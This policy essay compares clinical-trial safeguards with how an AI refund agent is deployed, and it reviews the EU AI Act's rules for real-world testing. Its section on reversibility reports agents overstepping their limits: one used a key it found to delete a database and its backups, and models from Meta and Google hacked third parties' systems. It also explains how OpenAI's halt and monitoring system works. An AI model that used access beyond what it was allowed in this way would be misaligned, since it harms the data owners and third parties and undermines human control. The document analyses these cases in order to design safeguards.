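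Disclosure is the easiest substitute for consent, but most of the agents in the AI Agent Index don't disclose by default that they are AI. The refund agent's emails already include a registration number, but a customer could easily mistake it for an order number, so the first line should state plainly that an AI system wrote the email. The agent reads the customer's first message before it can disclose anything, so the retailer should also put a notice beside the email address on its website.

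Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure alone isn't enough, because AI systems can mislead people into finding them credible. An agent could disclose that it is an AI and still write, "I know how you feel. I lost a parcel last week." The retailer should also forbid the agent from inventing experiences.

Customers also need a way to act on the notice. If they can ask for an employee but must then wait three weeks, most will stay with the agent even if they dislike it. A real alternative would raise the retailer's staff costs. If 5% of customers asked for an employee and each case took ten minutes, this would add about 83 hours of work a month, or roughly half of one full-time job.

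Customers who opt out could leave the agent with mostly easy cases. The primary endpoint already counts cases the agent hands to employees, so the retailer should also count cases in which the customer asked for an employee, and publish their number.

Customers may object to the research even if they accept the agent. The retailer plans to let reviewers read thousands of emails and to keep 1,000 cases for testing new versions. It could follow Penda by removing identifying details and letting people withdraw. But deleting a withdrawn case from a file would change the file's hash. If the retailer publishes a separate hash for each stored case, it can delete one and the others will still match.

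| Entry | Text filed before deployment |
|---|---|
| People affected | Customers who write to us, people named in their orders or messages, couriers, and anyone who receives an email or payment by mistake. We have not asked any of them to consent to the agent. |
| Notice | A notice beside our email address, and the first line of every email from the agent, will say that customers are dealing with an AI system. The agent may not claim to be a person or invent experiences. |
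| Way out | Any customer can ask for an employee at any point and will get a reply within two working days. We will count these cases in the primary endpoint and publish their number. |
| Use of messages | We will remove names and contact details before reviewers read a case or we store it for testing. The agent's emails will explain this use. Customers can withdraw a case until 15 days after the first three months end, and we will publish the number of withdrawals. |
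| People we harm by mistake | If the agent sends someone's details or money to the wrong person, we will tell the customer concerned within two days of discovering it, and explain how to complain and claim compensation. |

Gift recipients still won't hear about the agent unless something goes wrong. The retailer could email them all, but that would use their contact details for a purpose they never agreed to. The retailer would do better to hide recipients' names and addresses from the agent unless the case depends on those details.

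## Reversibility: stopping a trial and stopping an agent

If the refund agent emails a gift recipient's address to a stranger, the retailer can switch the agent off within minutes, but the stranger will still have the address. Damage from a drug may likewise remain after a patient stops taking it, so researchers limit how many people take the drug before its risks are clear.

### How a trial limits harm

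Researchers usually give a new drug first to between 20 and 100 people, then to a few hundred, and then to as many as 3,000. They plan the number for each phase in advance, and start the next phase only if the results so far look safe enough. If a drug permanently damaged the hearing of 1 in 20 people who took it, a first trial of 40 people would harm about 2 of them, whereas a company that went straight to 3,000 people would harm about 150.

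Many early trials also follow a stopping rule, and one of the simplest is the "3+3" rule for finding a tolerable dose. Researchers give three patients a low dose. If none has a severe reaction, the next three patients get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the researchers go higher only if none of those three reacts badly. Once two patients have had severe reactions at the same dose, the researchers stop raising it. If p is the chance that a patient reacts severely, the chance of moving up to the next dose is

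(1 − p)^3 + 3p(1 − p)^2 × (1 − p)^3

The first term covers three patients without a reaction, and the second covers one reaction in the first three patients followed by none in the next three. The researchers would move up 91% of the time from a dose that harms 10% of patients, and 17% of the time from a dose that harms half of them. The rule therefore makes mistakes, but the researchers have to decide after at most six patients have received a given dose.

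Larger trials often have a data monitoring committee. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), which the FDA still listed as draft guidance in July 2026, describes it as a group of experts who regularly review the data and recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The company or institution running the trial sets up the committee, but the members should be independent of it. They are often the only people who can see safety and efficacy results by treatment group during the trial.

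The committee needs that access because many harms also happen without the drug. Suppose a trial of older patients gives half of them the drug and half a placebo, and 12 patients have heart attacks. A doctor who sees only the total can't tell whether the drug is to blame. If the committee sees that 10 of the 12 were taking the drug, it has reason to worry, because a harmless drug would produce a split at least that bad only about 2% of the time. Other reactions are so unusual that a single case can implicate the drug. The FDA's example is Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction.

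US rules require a data monitoring committee only for emergency research without consent, although the FDA strongly recommends one whenever participants risk death or serious illness. ClinicalTrials.gov has an optional yes-or-no field for whether a trial has a committee, so a reader can learn that one exists but not what would make it recommend stopping the trial.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which found that two heart drugs raised the death rate, had such a committee. The committee recommended stopping both drugs in 1989, after 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died. The trial had at least limited the number of patients it exposed, whereas doctors outside it had been prescribing the same drugs with no such limit.

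### Switching off the refund agent

Software is easier to withdraw than a drug. The retailer can stop every copy of the agent at once and restore the previous version, while a drug can stay in a patient's body after the trial stops. But stopping the agent doesn't undo the emails it has sent or the payments it has made. A single fault can also affect every copy, whereas a careless employee makes mistakes only in their own cases. For example, if a new version of the agent sends each reply to the previous customer's address, every copy will do it.

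At 10,000 cases a month, the agent handles about 14 an hour. If that fault began on a Friday evening and nobody noticed for 60 hours, it would affect about 830 cases. If 30 retailers of the same size used the same version, the fault would affect about 25,000.

The retailer can repair some of the agent's mistakes more easily than others. It can pay the rest of a refund that was too small, and it can ask for the excess back if a refund was too large, though the customer may have spent the money. It can reverse a wrong refusal only if it finds the customer, who may have given up and bought a replacement. If the agent leaks an address, the retailer can't undo the leak and can only warn the person concerned. The retailer already plans to record which version handled each case, and it could use those records to find everyone who dealt with a faulty version.

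Rolling back the software can also be difficult. The supplier may have retired the old model, in which case the work returns to employees. At ten minutes a case, 10,000 cases a month would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly ten full-time jobs. If the retailer has cut those jobs, stopping the agent would leave thousands of customers without a reply, and a manager who suspects a fault may hesitate to do it. The retailer therefore needs a plan for handling cases without the agent.

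### How often agents do something irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how often agents take irreversible actions, based on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the service that lets other companies' software use its Claude models. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as opening a file or sending a message. Of these calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible; Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer.

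These figures come from one company, and agents built on other models may behave differently. Claude assigned the labels, and privacy limits kept Anthropic from inspecting most of the underlying data. When staff checked some of the labels, Claude had sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%. But a customer's employees may review an agent's work at a later stage that Anthropic can't see. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests that affected nobody.

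Anthropic also had to judge each call separately, because it couldn't reliably link the calls that belonged to one task. That matters because a small share of calls can affect a large share of tasks. In the sample, 0.8% is about 8,000 calls. If an agent takes 100 steps to finish a task, and each step independently has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible action is

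1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 55%

The steps in a real task aren't independent. A programmer might be able to undo all 100 changes an agent makes while repairing code, but if an agent running an email campaign sends 100 messages, nobody may be able to recall any of them. The average of 0.8 irreversible actions per 100-step task could mean that 80% of tasks contain exactly one, or that 10% contain eight each and the rest none, and we can't tell which from Anthropic's data.

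The average also depends heavily on the kind of work. Nearly half the calls in the sample were for software engineering, where programmers can often test a change before using it and restore the old version if it fails. Customer service made up no more than a few percent. Almost every case the refund agent handles ends with an email, which can't be unsent. If the agent makes ten tool calls per case, about 10% of its calls are irreversible, more than 12 times Anthropic's average. It would send about 10,000 emails a month, more than the total number of irreversible actions in Anthropic's sample.

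Most of those emails will do no harm, so the share of irreversible actions is a poor measure of danger by itself. It is more useful for showing where a mistake would be hard to correct. Anthropic also found human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% of calls on complex ones, where the work is harder to follow.

### Agents that deleted data

In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus model was doing a routine task at a startup called PocketOS. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent found an access key in the company's code, used it to reach the live database, and deleted the database and its backups. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) also reports that the deletion took nine seconds.

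Deleting a database is normally reversible if there is a backup, so an outsider who saw only the command might have classed it as recoverable. The deletion was much more dangerous at PocketOS because the agent could also reach the backups. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends partly on what else the agent has permission to do.

In a second case, in July, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that backups restored only part of the data and that the developer had given the agent unrestricted rights. In both cases, narrower permissions would have helped more than a faster off switch.

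An agent can also damage someone else's property. In early August 2026, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had reached the internet and hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company made a configuration error. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), which covers the disclosure, also reports that US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Such a switch could have ended the attack sooner, but shutting down the model wouldn't have repaired the hacked system.

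Nobody knows how common these failures are. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells protection against such damage. Its list also can't give a failure rate without a count of the tasks that agents completed safely.

### What a 35-second halt can stop

In November 2026, OpenAI described a central system for stopping the models it uses in research. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the mechanism. A monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. When the job next asks the model for output, the software checks whether it still has permission and refuses the request. OpenAI is trying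 to remove the delay, which arises because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions.

The system also refuses requests if Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it. The refund agent would sensibly have the same default, so if the payment company can't reach the registry to check that a record is valid, it should hold the refund until it can. Control Room itself wouldn't help the retailer, because it covers OpenAI's research, and OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements.

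A 35-second halt is fast for a research lab but too slow for some accidents. PocketOS lost its database in about a quarter of that time. A coding agent allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. At a steady pace, it would still have deleted about 16,000 files if someone had ordered a halt at the first deletion and the halt had taken 35 seconds.

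Noticing a problem usually takes longer than stopping the software. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picked up worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. Under those rules, a model might have run for about an hour before anyone ordered it to stop. The later system can also pause some jobs automatically, which would shorten the wait.

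OpenAI's August rule is stricter than the usual arrangement in medicine in one respect, because OpenAI's teams have to show that it is safe to continue, while a trial's monitoring committee has to persuade the sponsor to stop. But Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, reports that an earlier alert at OpenAI hadn't led to the expected stop. A deployer should therefore test its halt procedure regularly, including whether the person on duty responds.

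### Approvals, delays and smaller launches

Requiring a person's approval before an agent acts can prevent harm that stopping the agent later could not undo. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes settings that let users always allow an action, require approval for it, or block it. A user might let the agent read a calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation. Users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests, so Anthropic also lets them approve a whole plan at the start.

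Anthropic's usage data suggest that people grow tired of approving every step, or at least come to trust the agent. New users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with long experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that rules shouldn't require a human to approve every action. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion is reasonable for work that someone can inspect and undo. However, a customer who receives a wrong refusal can't interrupt the agent before it sends the email.

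The retailer could require an employee's approval only for the emails most likely to hurt someone. The existing $200 limit protects the retailer from overpaying but doesn't help a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses. If the agent would refuse a refund in 10% of cases, and an employee needs three minutes to check each one, checking all the refusals would take about 50 hours a month. Checking every email at the same speed would take 500 hours, or about three full-time jobs, and the employees would probably start clicking "approve" without reading.

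A delay can make other actions reversible, which the EU requires in some real-world tests of AI. If the retailer held each refund until the next working day, it could cancel the day's payments after discovering a fault. Customers already expect to wait a few days for a refund, so they would lose little. Holding emails for ten minutes would give software time to check them for another customer's name or address.

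Starting with fewer customers would limit the harm from faults that these checks miss. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* now describes separate safeguards for research, internal use, and external release. These stages resemble trial phases, but each trial phase also has a planned number of participants. A company that moves a model from its staff to the public can expose millions of people to it almost at once unless it sets a limit.

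The retailer planned to switch its agent on for everyone who writes in, but it could begin with 100 cases, then 1,000, while employees handle the rest. If a fault affects 1 case in 50, the first stage would have an 87% chance of revealing it, and the fault would affect about two customers. At full volume, the same fault would affect about 200 customers in a month. Small stages are much worse at finding rare faults. A fault that affects 1 case in 1,000 would have only a 10% chance of appearing in the first 100 cases and a 63% chance in the next 1,000.

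Reading all 1,100 cases at five minutes each would take about 92 hours, so two reviewers could finish in little more than a week. The full launch would start roughly two weeks later than planned. The FDA recommends similar measures, such as pausing before each increase in dose, for trials that finish too quickly for a committee to meet in the usual way.

### A stopping rule for the refund agent

Some errors should stop the agent the first time they happen. If software finds that the agent has sent one customer's details to another, every copy may have the same fault, and leaving them running would probably cause another leak.

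The retailer predicts up to two payments to the wrong person in three months, so it should expect to stop the agent regularly if it applies the same rule to them. It could instead stop the agent if two occur within 1,000 consecutive cases. If these errors are independent and occur at a rate of two in 30,000 cases, this rule has about an 11% chance of stopping the agent unnecessarily during the three months. If a fault raises the rate to 1 in 200, the second error will occur after about 400 cases on average, or 29 hours.

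Wrong decisions about refunds take longer to find because people have to grade them. If the named reviewer withholds those grades from managers until the three months end, only the reviewer can act on them before then. Suppose the reviewer must stop the agent if it has settled fewer than 440 of the first 500 correctly. The chance of stopping it is about 0.1% if its true accuracy is the 92% that the retailer predicts, and about 97% if its true accuracy is 85%. Stopping early for poor results doesn't make it easier for a bad agent to pass, so the retailer doesn't need to adjust its final analysis to guard against a false claim of success.

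This second rule is slow. The retailer's sample of 2,000 cases covers three months, so the first 500 come from about the first three weeks, and each needs 14 days before anyone can grade it. By then the agent will have handled about 12,000 cases at full volume. The rule can protect later customers, but for those first 12,000 cases the retailer has to rely on the smaller launch stages, the automatic checks and the employees who approve refusals.

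Whoever is authorized to stop the agent needs to be able to do so without asking permission. The director who owns the agent may be asleep or may have promised savings from it, so the employee in charge of customer service on each shift should be able to stop it too. The stop needs to cover the agent's emails as well as its payments, because the agent could otherwise keep sending wrong refusals and other people's details.

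| Entry | Text filed before deployment |
|---|---|
| Irreversible actions | The agent can send emails and pay refunds. We hold emails for ten minutes and refunds until the next working day, and can cancel them until then. The agent can't change or delete order records or reach our backups. |
| Approvals | An employee must approve any email that refuses a refund, and every email in the first 100 cases. |
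| Exposure cap | The agent will handle 100 cases, then 1,000, then all cases. After each of the first two stages, we will pause until reviewers have read every case. The three months for the primary endpoint begin when the agent starts handling all cases, and we will publish the earlier results separately. Each later version will handle 1,000 live cases before it replaces the old one. |
| Stopping rule | Software will stop the agent if it sends one customer's details to another, or pays the wrong person twice within 1,000 consecutive cases. The named reviewer will stop it if it has settled fewer than 440 of the first 500 graded cases correctly. |
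| Who can stop it | The named director, the named reviewer and the customer service manager on duty can each stop all emails and payments without consulting anyone. Restarting the agent requires the agreement of both the director and the reviewer. |
| Halt test and replacement staff | We will test the halt every month and publish how long it took. We will keep enough trained employees, or a contract with an outside firm, to handle all cases within five working days if the agent stops. |

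The promise of replacement staff is probably the most expensive entry in the record, and a retailer that hoped to save ten salaries may resist it. The retailer could keep fewer people by accepting longer waits during a stoppage, as long as it publishes the longer wait before launch.

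## The European Union's rules for testing AI in real-world conditions

The retailer chose the refund agent's limits itself, including the wait before each payment, but the EU's AI Act sets rules for companies that want to test high-risk AI systems on real people before release. Under Article 60, a company must write a plan, submit it for approval, register the test and be able to reverse the system's decisions. Article 61 governs how the company asks participants for consent. These two articles are the part of the Act closest to the rules for clinical trials.

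High-risk uses include analysing CVs, marking school exams and assessing loan applications, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). A test that meets all the conditions in Article 60 doesn't legally count as releasing the system, which gives companies a reason to meet those conditions. Different rules apply in regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop systems under an authority's supervision.

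### The conditions for a test

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 60* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a software company that wants to test a CV-sorting tool with an employer that is hiring must first write a testing plan. The plan covers the test's objectives, methods, place, participants, duration and monitoring. The company sends it to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products comply with the law. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires explicit approval.

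This deadline stops a slow authority from blocking a test, but a test can then start without any official having read the plan. Article 60 doesn't add an ethics committee, though it leaves in place any ethical review that other laws require.

The company then registers the test and gets a number that is unique across the EU. It can run the test for up to six months, and for up to six more if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why it needs the extra time. Article 60 has no procedure for other changes to the plan, such as a new measure of success or a new version of the tool.

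Each job applicant in the test must give informed consent. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, the company must explain the test's purpose and duration, any inconvenience, and how to have the tool's decision reversed or disregarded. Applicants can refuse, or withdraw later, without giving a reason or losing anything. They can also have their personal data deleted.

Requiring consent will usually make the test smaller. If 5,000 people apply for jobs in six months and 40% agree to take part, the company has 2,000 cases. Even if the tool makes no serious errors in them, the company can rule out only a serious error rate above about 1.5 in 1,000. The applicants who agree may also differ from those who refuse.

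Police and other law enforcement bodies can test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. The test and its outcome must then have no negative effect on the people involved. The Zurich researchers also argued that asking for consent would have ruined their experiment, but Article 60 doesn't allow a software company to skip consent for that reason.

During the test, qualified people with the authority to act must oversee the tool, and inspectors can visit without warning. The company must report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the amended Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the company generally has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, or 10 days for a death. If the company can't reduce the danger immediately, it must suspend or end the test.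 It doesn't have to report ordinary mistakes, such as ranking a good applicant too low, unless they amount to a serious incident, such as illegal discrimination.

The company must also ensure that the tool's predictions, recommendations and decisions can be "effectively reversed and disregarded". If the employer rejects an applicant on the tool's recommendation and fills the job, correcting the ranking later won't help that applicant. The employer could avoid this by letting recruiters decide without the tool and comparing their decisions with the tool's afterwards.

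An agent is harder to test this way because it acts on its own decisions. A company can reverse an agent's decision to refuse a refund, but it can't unsend the email telling the customer about it. Article 60 doesn't settle whether a correction would be enough, so one authority might reject any test in which an agent sends messages, while another might accept a promise to send an apology.

### What the register contains

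According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex IX*, the company must fill in five fields and keep them up to date: the test's number, the names and contact details of the companies involved, a brief description of the system and its purpose, a summary of the test plan, and any suspension or termination of the test. These fields cover much less than a clinical trial registry does.

| Information | Clinical trial registry | EU register of AI tests |
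|---|---|---|
| What researchers are testing | The named treatment | A brief description of the system and its intended purpose |
| Who may take part | Required | Only if the company includes it in its summary of the plan |
| Primary endpoint | Required, with the time of measurement | Not required |
| Early end | Recorded | Recorded |
| Results | Required for certain trials | No field; the company reports the final outcomes to the authority |

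The company could summarise its plan as "a four-month test of how accurately the tool ranks applicants for office jobs". That would be true, but "accurately" could mean that the tool agrees with experienced recruiters or that the people it favours later do well in the job. The company could pick whichever definition gave the better result. The full plan might name a measure, since it has to describe the methods, but the Act doesn't explicitly require the plan to include a primary endpoint either.

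### Who can see the entries

Most of the EU's database of marketed high-risk systems will be public, but under Article 71(4), only market surveillance authorities and the European Commission can see the entries for tests, unless the company agrees to make them public. An applicant in the CV test may therefore be unable to look up the registration number they receive.

The Act sets no deadline for a company to agree to publication. A company that tested five versions of its tool could wait for the results and then publish only the entries for the two that did well. Readers would face the same problem as doctors who saw only the successful antidepressant trials.

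Officials would know more, because they could see all five entries and the company would have to report the final outcomes. The register is therefore closer to the FDA's internal files than to ClinicalTrials.gov. Sandboxes have a similar limit. An authority writes a report when a company leaves, but can publish it only if the company agrees.

### What changed in 2026

Article 60 originally covered only the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit. A July 2026 amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), extended it to AI in several kinds of product that have their own safety laws, including medical devices. A company that makes software for reading X-rays can now test it under Article 60, but must still follow any testing rules for medical devices.

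The same law added *Article 60a* for a separate group of products, including cars and aircraft. It also moved machinery into that group. National governments decide whether to allow real-world tests of AI in these products. If they do, the company and the authority must agree on a testing plan, and the rules on consent, oversight, incidents and the time limit still apply.

Article 60a doesn't carry over the duty to register the test or the requirement that people can reverse the system's decisions. National governments can add both. Leaving out reversibility is understandable, since nobody can undo a car's swerve, but the fact that such decisions can't be undone is also a reason to want a better public record. It is unclear whose consent a carmaker would need, because the Act defines a test subject as someone who "participates", which clearly includes a passenger but may not include a pedestrian.

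The 2026 law also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reasons stated in the law were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The testing rules kept their original date of 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*.

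For now, the EU's rules make formal testing less attractive than going straight to market. A company that runs a formal test of its CV tool in early 2027 needs a plan, approval and every applicant's consent. If it puts the tool on the market instead, it avoids those conditions, and the main high-risk duties won't apply until December 2027. Data protection and discrimination laws apply in both cases.

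A company that releases its system early may keep this advantage, because systems already on the market by the new deadline are exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warned that this could leave some sensitive systems permanently outside the rules. An agent that gets a new model every six weeks might lose the exemption quickly, but only if a new model counts as a significant change.

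Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the start dates for the duty to report incidents with high-risk systems. But Article 60 contains a separate duty to report incidents during tests, so the testing duty probably applies already.

### Whether anyone has used the rules

The Act requires the Commission to specify in detail what a testing plan must contain, but the Commission doesn't appear to have done so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal list of the rules the Commission planned to work on in 2026. The summary includes sandboxes and the enforcement of rules for general-purpose models, but not testing plans. When the Commission writes the rules for testing plans, it could require a primary endpoint and a procedure for amending the plan without changing the Act.

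A company also has to register its test in a database before starting, but the database appears to be delayed until the second half of 2027, so the company may be unable to register until then. The European Commission has built a trial version, but its *Frequently Asked Questions* explain only how to register systems, not tests.

No registered test has come to public attention. That is weak evidence that there have been none, because the entries are confidential by default.

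### What falls outside the rules

Article 60 applies only before a company puts a high-risk system on the market or into service. After that, the company must monitor the system's performance for as long as it is in use, following a written plan. This plan is the nearest thing in the Act to a design record for a system in daily use, but it is part of the company's technical documentation and doesn't have to be public. The 2026 law also replaced a compulsory template for these plans with guidance and an optional template, due by September 2027.

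Most AI systems never face these duties. While preparing the Act, the European Commission estimated that 85% of systems would have no requirements at all, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* about the Act. General-purpose agents are hard to classify because the high-risk list depends largely on what a system is for. A developer that sells a general office assistant may not have to treat it as high-risk, even though some customers could use it to sort CVs. The Act has separate rules for the models behind such assistants.

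Accidents during testing can also fall outside Article 60, because a company can't register a real-world test that it doesn't know it is running. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies by guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise. Google hadn't meant to involve those companies, so it had no reason to file a plan for testing on them or ask for their consent.

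### Whether the refund agent would be covered

A retailer outside the EU must still follow the Act if people in the EU use its agent's output, including its answers to customers there. But the refund agent's work isn't on the high-risk list, so Article 60 almost certainly doesn't apply to it. The retailer's main duty under the Act is to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system. Clancy (2026) notes in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that the high-risk rules were delayed but this duty was not. The retailer's record already promises such a notice.

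If the retailer used the agent to decide who could buy on credit, Article 60 would probably cover a trial run. The natural test would be the first 1,100 cases, which would fit easily within six months. The retailer would need an authority's approval, whereas its named reviewer can only object. It would also need each customer's consent. If half agreed, it would have to ask about 2,200 people, roughly a week's customers. Asking for consent is practical for a short test, but not for every customer who writes in.

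The refund agent's current plan would have trouble with the reversibility condition. The retailer can cancel a payment until the next working day, but it can cancel an email for only ten minutes. It can still borrow something useful from Article 61, which requires companies to explain how people can have a decision disregarded. The record already lets customers ask for an employee, but it doesn't promise that the employee will ignore what the agent decided. Two more entries deal with this and with the agent's legal status:

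| Entry | Text filed before deployment |
|---|---|
| Status under EU law | We have concluded that the agent is not a high-risk system under the AI Act, because it handles complaints about orders and does not decide who may buy on credit. We attach our reasons. |
| Fresh decision | Any customer can ask us to disregard the agent's decision. An employee who took no part in it will decide the case again within five working days. We will publish the number of requests and how often the employee reached a different decision. |

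If 2% of customers asked for a fresh decision and each decision took ten minutes, employees would spend about 33 hours a month on this work. The share of decisions that employees overturned would also help the retailer find mistakes that its software can't detect.

### Complaints that the rules are too heavy or too light

EU lawmakers partly accept that the Act is too burdensome, and the 2026 law describes the compliance burden as "heavier than expected". In a document published by the Council of the EU, the Commission argued that broader real-world testing would help important industries such as carmaking. Businesses have also objected to registration. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that industry largely welcomed a proposal, since abandoned, to stop registering systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules. Civil society groups and some legislators feared that the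 change would create a loophole.

Other critics think the Act protects people too little. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) describes it as a space for "perpetual experimentation" and argues that this makes the rules less stable. After the Gemini incident and similar ones at Anthropic and OpenAI, Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience called current safeguards against AI threats "entirely inadequate". He meant safeguards in general, and stricter rules for testing CV tools would do little to reduce the dangers he had in mind.

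Critics who find Article 60 too strict and critics who find it too weak both have a point. Asking every applicant for consent is a lot of work for a company whose tool only makes suggestions that recruiters check, while a general-purpose agent with access to someone's email and bank account may need no testing plan. Delaying the rules eases the burden on the company but doesn't address the lack of testing requirements for such agents.

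Making test entries public by default would be an improvement that takes little extra work, because companies already have to write them. The Commission could let a company withhold details for a stated reason and period, as Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest for agents. Adding a primary endpoint to the entries would take more thought, but a company that has planned a test properly should already have one.
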